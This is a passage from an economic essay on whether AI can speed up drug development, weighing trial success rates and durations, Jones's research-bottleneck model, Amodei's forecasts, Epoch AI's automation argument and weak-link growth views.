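| With Phase 2 success doubled | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

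The number of Phase 3 trials per approval would stay the same, so the cost would fall by less than half. Even so, IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharma R&D* reports that, in its modelling, raising success rates is usually the best way to get more approvals from the same investment.

A higher success rate can greatly shorten the wait for the first drug that works, even though each drug takes just as long to develop. Suppose one candidate for an untreatable disease enters trials each year, each has a 6.7% chance of success, and development takes ten years. On average, the first to succeed is the fifteenth candidate, which enters trials 14 years after the first one, so patients wait about 24 years. The table shows what would shorten that wait.

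| Change | Average wait with one candidate a year | With ten candidates a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 11.4 years |
| Success rate doubled | 16.5 years | 10.6 years |
| Development time halved | 19 years | 6.4 years |

A better success rate helps more than faster trials when candidates are scarce, but the length of the trials matters most when AI supplies plenty of them. The calculation assumes that each candidate has an independent chance of success, whereas ten drugs that block the same wrong protein will all fail.

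A high success rate doesn't guarantee that companies will run trials. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and nearly 84% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap osteoporosis drugs already exist, which probably also discourages companies.

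Broader evidence suggests that long trials discourage investment. In 2015 Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams compared blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts early surrogate endpoints, with solid tumours, for which it accepts them about half the time. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. Teslo cites their estimate that bringing treatments to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Shorter trials could therefore lead to more drugs, as well as bringing them to market sooner.

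So far, drug development has not become faster overall. The median time in clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruitment lengthened from 14.9 to 16.3 months between 2024 and 2025, partly because the mix of trials changed. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials recruited faster but made up a larger share of the total. A drug that finished a ten-year path in 2025 started it in 2015, so these figures are weak evidence of what today's AI can do.

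### How much progress a research budget buys

Amdahl's law doesn't allow for a laboratory that moves money to where it is most useful. The economist Benjamin Jones included this in a model he published in September 2025. It shows how much faster a field would progress with the same budget if machines improved, and its starting point is:

Ż = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all research tasks)^(1/θ)

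The symbols mean:

- Z is what the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a heart disease, and Ż is how fast it improves.
- ζ (zeta) is a constant that sets the scale.
- φ (phi) shows whether progress gets easier as Z rises (above zero) or harder (below zero).
- r is how much of a task gets done. For a task done by machines it is m × x, the machines' productivity times the quantity of machines. For one done by people it is H × l, their productivity times the amount of labour.
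- θ (theta) shows how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. The lower it is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

Two more symbols describe the state of technology. Gamma (γ) is the share of tasks that machines do, and M is the machines' average productivity at those tasks. AI can raise either.

The table shows how θ affects the average output of two equally important tasks when one of them improves. Both tasks start with an output of 1.

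| θ | Type of average | One task rises to 100 | One task rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | Smallest value | 1 | 1 |

Amdahl's law is the harmonic case, and Jones uses it for his main examples. He also assumes that machines and other non-labour costs take a third of research spending, roughly as US and OECD statistics suggest, and that machines do half the tasks. The laboratory divides its budget between people and machines in the best way. Progress then speeds up by a factor of:

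1 ÷ [K × (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) ÷ (γ × √λ) + ρ × (1 − K)]²

K is the machines' share of spending before the change, λ (lambda) is how many times more productive machines become, and ρ (rho) is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. As λ grows without limit, the first term in the square brackets approaches zero and the factor approaches 1 ÷ [ρ × (1 − K)]². If K is one third and people still do all their present tasks (ρ = 1), the factor approaches 1 ÷ (2/3)², or 2.25.

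Much of what these statistics count as machines is buildings, microscopes and chemicals, which AI may not improve. If AI does only half the machine tasks, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − K/2)², or 1.44. The table also gives results for machines that are 100 times as productive, since unlimited productivity is impossible.

| Tasks that AI improves or takes over | Speed-up if 100 times as productive | Speed-up if productivity is unlimited |
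|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 1.4 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 3.4 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 6.8 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 59 | 225 |

AI would therefore speed up progress far more by taking over more tasks than by excelling at a few. To make progress ten times as fast, it would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it did them. The last tasks matter most, because going from 90% to 95% would raise the limit on the speedup fourfold, to 900 times.

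The 2.25 in the second row is larger than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives when a third of the work becomes instant, because it assumes the laboratory also hires more people. Once machines cost almost nothing to use, the laboratory can spend that third of its budget on staff instead. It then has 1.5 times as much human work, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The larger figure makes sense for a laboratory that needs more chemists. Hiring more staff doesn't shorten a one-year drug trial, so 1.5 is the better guide there.

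### How strong the bottlenecks are

Researchers can estimate θ by varying the inputs to a project and seeing how the results change. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones did this in 2019 with teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields, comparing the impact of each team's work with the impact its members had achieved elsewhere. A team's impact depended more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. A high θ would have meant that one outstanding member could make up for weaker colleagues.

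Jones also looks at what happened when machines became vastly better at one important task. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, while an economist would need a lifetime to do it by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes greatly extended what scientists could see, but other parts of the research still limited progress. These cases are good evidence of strong bottlenecks when a machine does a narrow task, but weaker evidence about AI that can do many different tasks.

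The speedup depends heavily on the value of θ. If θ were −1/2 instead of −1, unlimited productivity at today's machine tasks would speed up progress 3.4 times instead of 2.25, and if AI also took over 90% of human tasks, the limit would rise from 225 times to 3,375. If θ were −2, the limits would be 1.8 times and 58 times. The 2019 estimate is based on differences between people on a team, who may depend on one another more or less than people and AI do. Jones suggests testing this directly by varying how much AI and human work goes into each task of a real project.

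The model also leaves out several things that affect when a product arrives:

- It measures progress per dollar, so waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover appears only as a cost.
- It holds wages fixed. If every laboratory used its savings to hire more scientists, their salaries would rise and each budget would buy fewer of them.
- It holds the list of tasks fixed, while new tools often create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who commented on the paper, notes that computers transformed particle physics but people still do a large share of the important tasks.
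- Its main results are for the initial speed-up. If ideas get harder to find, later gains will be smaller. EIG describes an estimate that keeping up the growth in transistors per chip takes 18 times as much research as in 1971, although Fort and colleagues found no general decline among US firms.

Progress in one field also has to combine with progress in others, which Jones calls a double bottleneck. Curing heart disease would lengthen lives, but many of the people it saved would later develop cancer or dementia.

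### Amodei's case for a century of biology in a decade

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He describes powerful AI as something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could also run experiments through robots or human assistants. The 5 to 10 years begin once such AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

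Amodei accepts that experiments, missing data and human institutions will heavily limit AI at first, but he expects it to find ways round many of these limits over time. For example, AI might develop a cell test that replaces an animal test, or help design a better system of clinical trials. Such changes to the steps would make calculations like the 12-year example out of date.

Amodei bases his argument for a tenfold gain in discoveries on the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and most don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit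 into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

This is a strong argument about discovery. The long delay before anyone turned CRISPR into a gene editor supports it, as does how quickly AI agents found ART, the similar enzyme system. Its weakness is that it relies on hindsight, since the ideas that worked look obvious only after someone has separated them from the many that didn't. Successful scientists also tend to get better laboratories and more money, so repeated success isn't purely a sign of skill.

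The argument about treatments is weaker. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that an excellent drug could go from start to finish in about a year. The COVID-19 vaccines took nine months, and he thinks two would have been possible. But infections were so common that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded its 170 cases within months, and governments had paid for doses in advance. A drug that slows dementia can't show its benefit that quickly, however good it is. Teslo objects that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed.

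The length of a trial also determines how fast researchers can learn from it. Suppose it takes three attempts to develop a drug for a disease, each based on the patient results from the one before. Testing all three drugs would take about three years if each trial took a year to produce results, but 12 if each took four, which is longer than the period Amodei's forecast covers. His prediction could therefore be right about scientific knowledge but wrong about the treatments available to patients.

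Anthropic's work with laboratories has begun with the easier part of the 12-year path. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents that analyse and label data and help coordinate projects. These tasks can add years to research, but they mostly fall within the first four years of the path.

### Epoch AI's case for automating ordinary work

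*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, argues that people like Amodei pay too much attention to research. It reports that US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research accounted for 0.2 percentage points of this and public research for roughly the same, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of know-how. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating ordinary jobs.

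Epoch AI also expects AI to take on ordinary jobs first. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six, only one of which is among the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using instruments or directing long projects. An AI that could do all of these could also do most other jobs.

The statistics probably understate the value of research. A factory buys a better machine because someone invented it, but the statistics count the purchase as investment. If inventions drive that investment, research explains closer to half of the growth. A cure for a painful disease can also be worth much more to patients than it adds to economic output.

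Epoch AI's prediction about which jobs AI will automate first has mixed support. AI agents found a new enzyme system before they could run a small shop at a profit, which is the opposite of the order the prediction suggests. But people still had to do the laboratory work on that enzyme, so the agents were far from automating a scientist's whole job.

Epoch AI's case is in some ways more relevant to products than Amodei's, because most of the 12-year path is not research. AI that could run factories, handle contracts and build laboratories would speed up steps that AI that was brilliant only at science would not, though it still wouldn't shorten a year of treatment.

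### The case for modest gains

Some economists accept that AI is improving very quickly but still expect modest effects. Conversable Economist takes this view in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), drawing on the work of Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) centers on weak links, which are tasks that hold back the rest of a chain. For example, computers invert matrices very fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which takes time.

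The best evidence for this view is that decades of automation have passed without an explosion in growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Over 50 years that compounds to a more than fourfold advantage, yet the overall economy grew steadily. In one of their scenarios, output is only 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

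But their results depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, fast enough to double the economy in less than six years. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because automation could come earlier than they assume. Weak links therefore don't by themselves imply slow growth. In the past, people automated one task after another with specialised machines, and the pace at which they did so may be a poor guide to AI that can learn many tasks at once.

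Besides the slow spread of new methods, EIG suggests that an ageing population and the political influence of large firms may hold growth back. But it accepts that AI could raise growth other than through research, for instance by making some goods and services cheaper to provide.

Modest gains could still make people much better off in the long run. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times as well off after 150 years, compared with about 15 times without the increase.

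### Where the positions part

Amodei and the sceptics could agree completely about research and still disagree about when products will arrive. If research on the 12-year drug became ten times as fast but the later steps took as long as they do now, the drug would arrive after 8.4 years. If the later steps also shrank to about a year, as Amodei thinks they can, it would arrive after about 1.4 years, seven years sooner.

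The main disagreement is over whether people can redesign those steps. Removing the gaps between trials requires no new science, but shortening the follow-up usually requires an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the outcome. For osteoporosis, Teslo found that getting bone density accepted as such a measurement took 12 years. The delay came mostly from scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process. AI could have done the analysis quickly, but only after companies had agreed to share their data. Amodei's view is therefore most convincing where the data already exist and least convincing for a new kind of drug that nobody has taken.

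Another disagreement is over how fast robots will spread. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically carry out is still a significant constraint. Software can spread in days, but someone has to build each robot. If the number of laboratory robots doubled every two years, a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years; if it doubled every year, a little over three. Epoch AI's forecast depends on robots even more than Amodei's does, because most workers' jobs include some physical tasks.

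The last disagreement is about institutions. Teslo compares clinical trials with housing in London, where builders have known for centuries how to build homes but planning rules prevent them from building enough, and better designs don't change those rules. Amodei expects AI to help governments improve such rules, and earlier reforms have sped up the process. For example, company fees paid for faster FDA reviews. Teslo reports that early trials in Australia start about twice as fast as in the United States, because an ethics committee can approve most of them without a separate review by the regulator. These reforms didn't need AI, so better AI may not be enough to bring about the next ones.

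Companies can remove some of the delay without new laws. For rentosertib, closing the gap between the Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials would have saved more time than making discovery instant.
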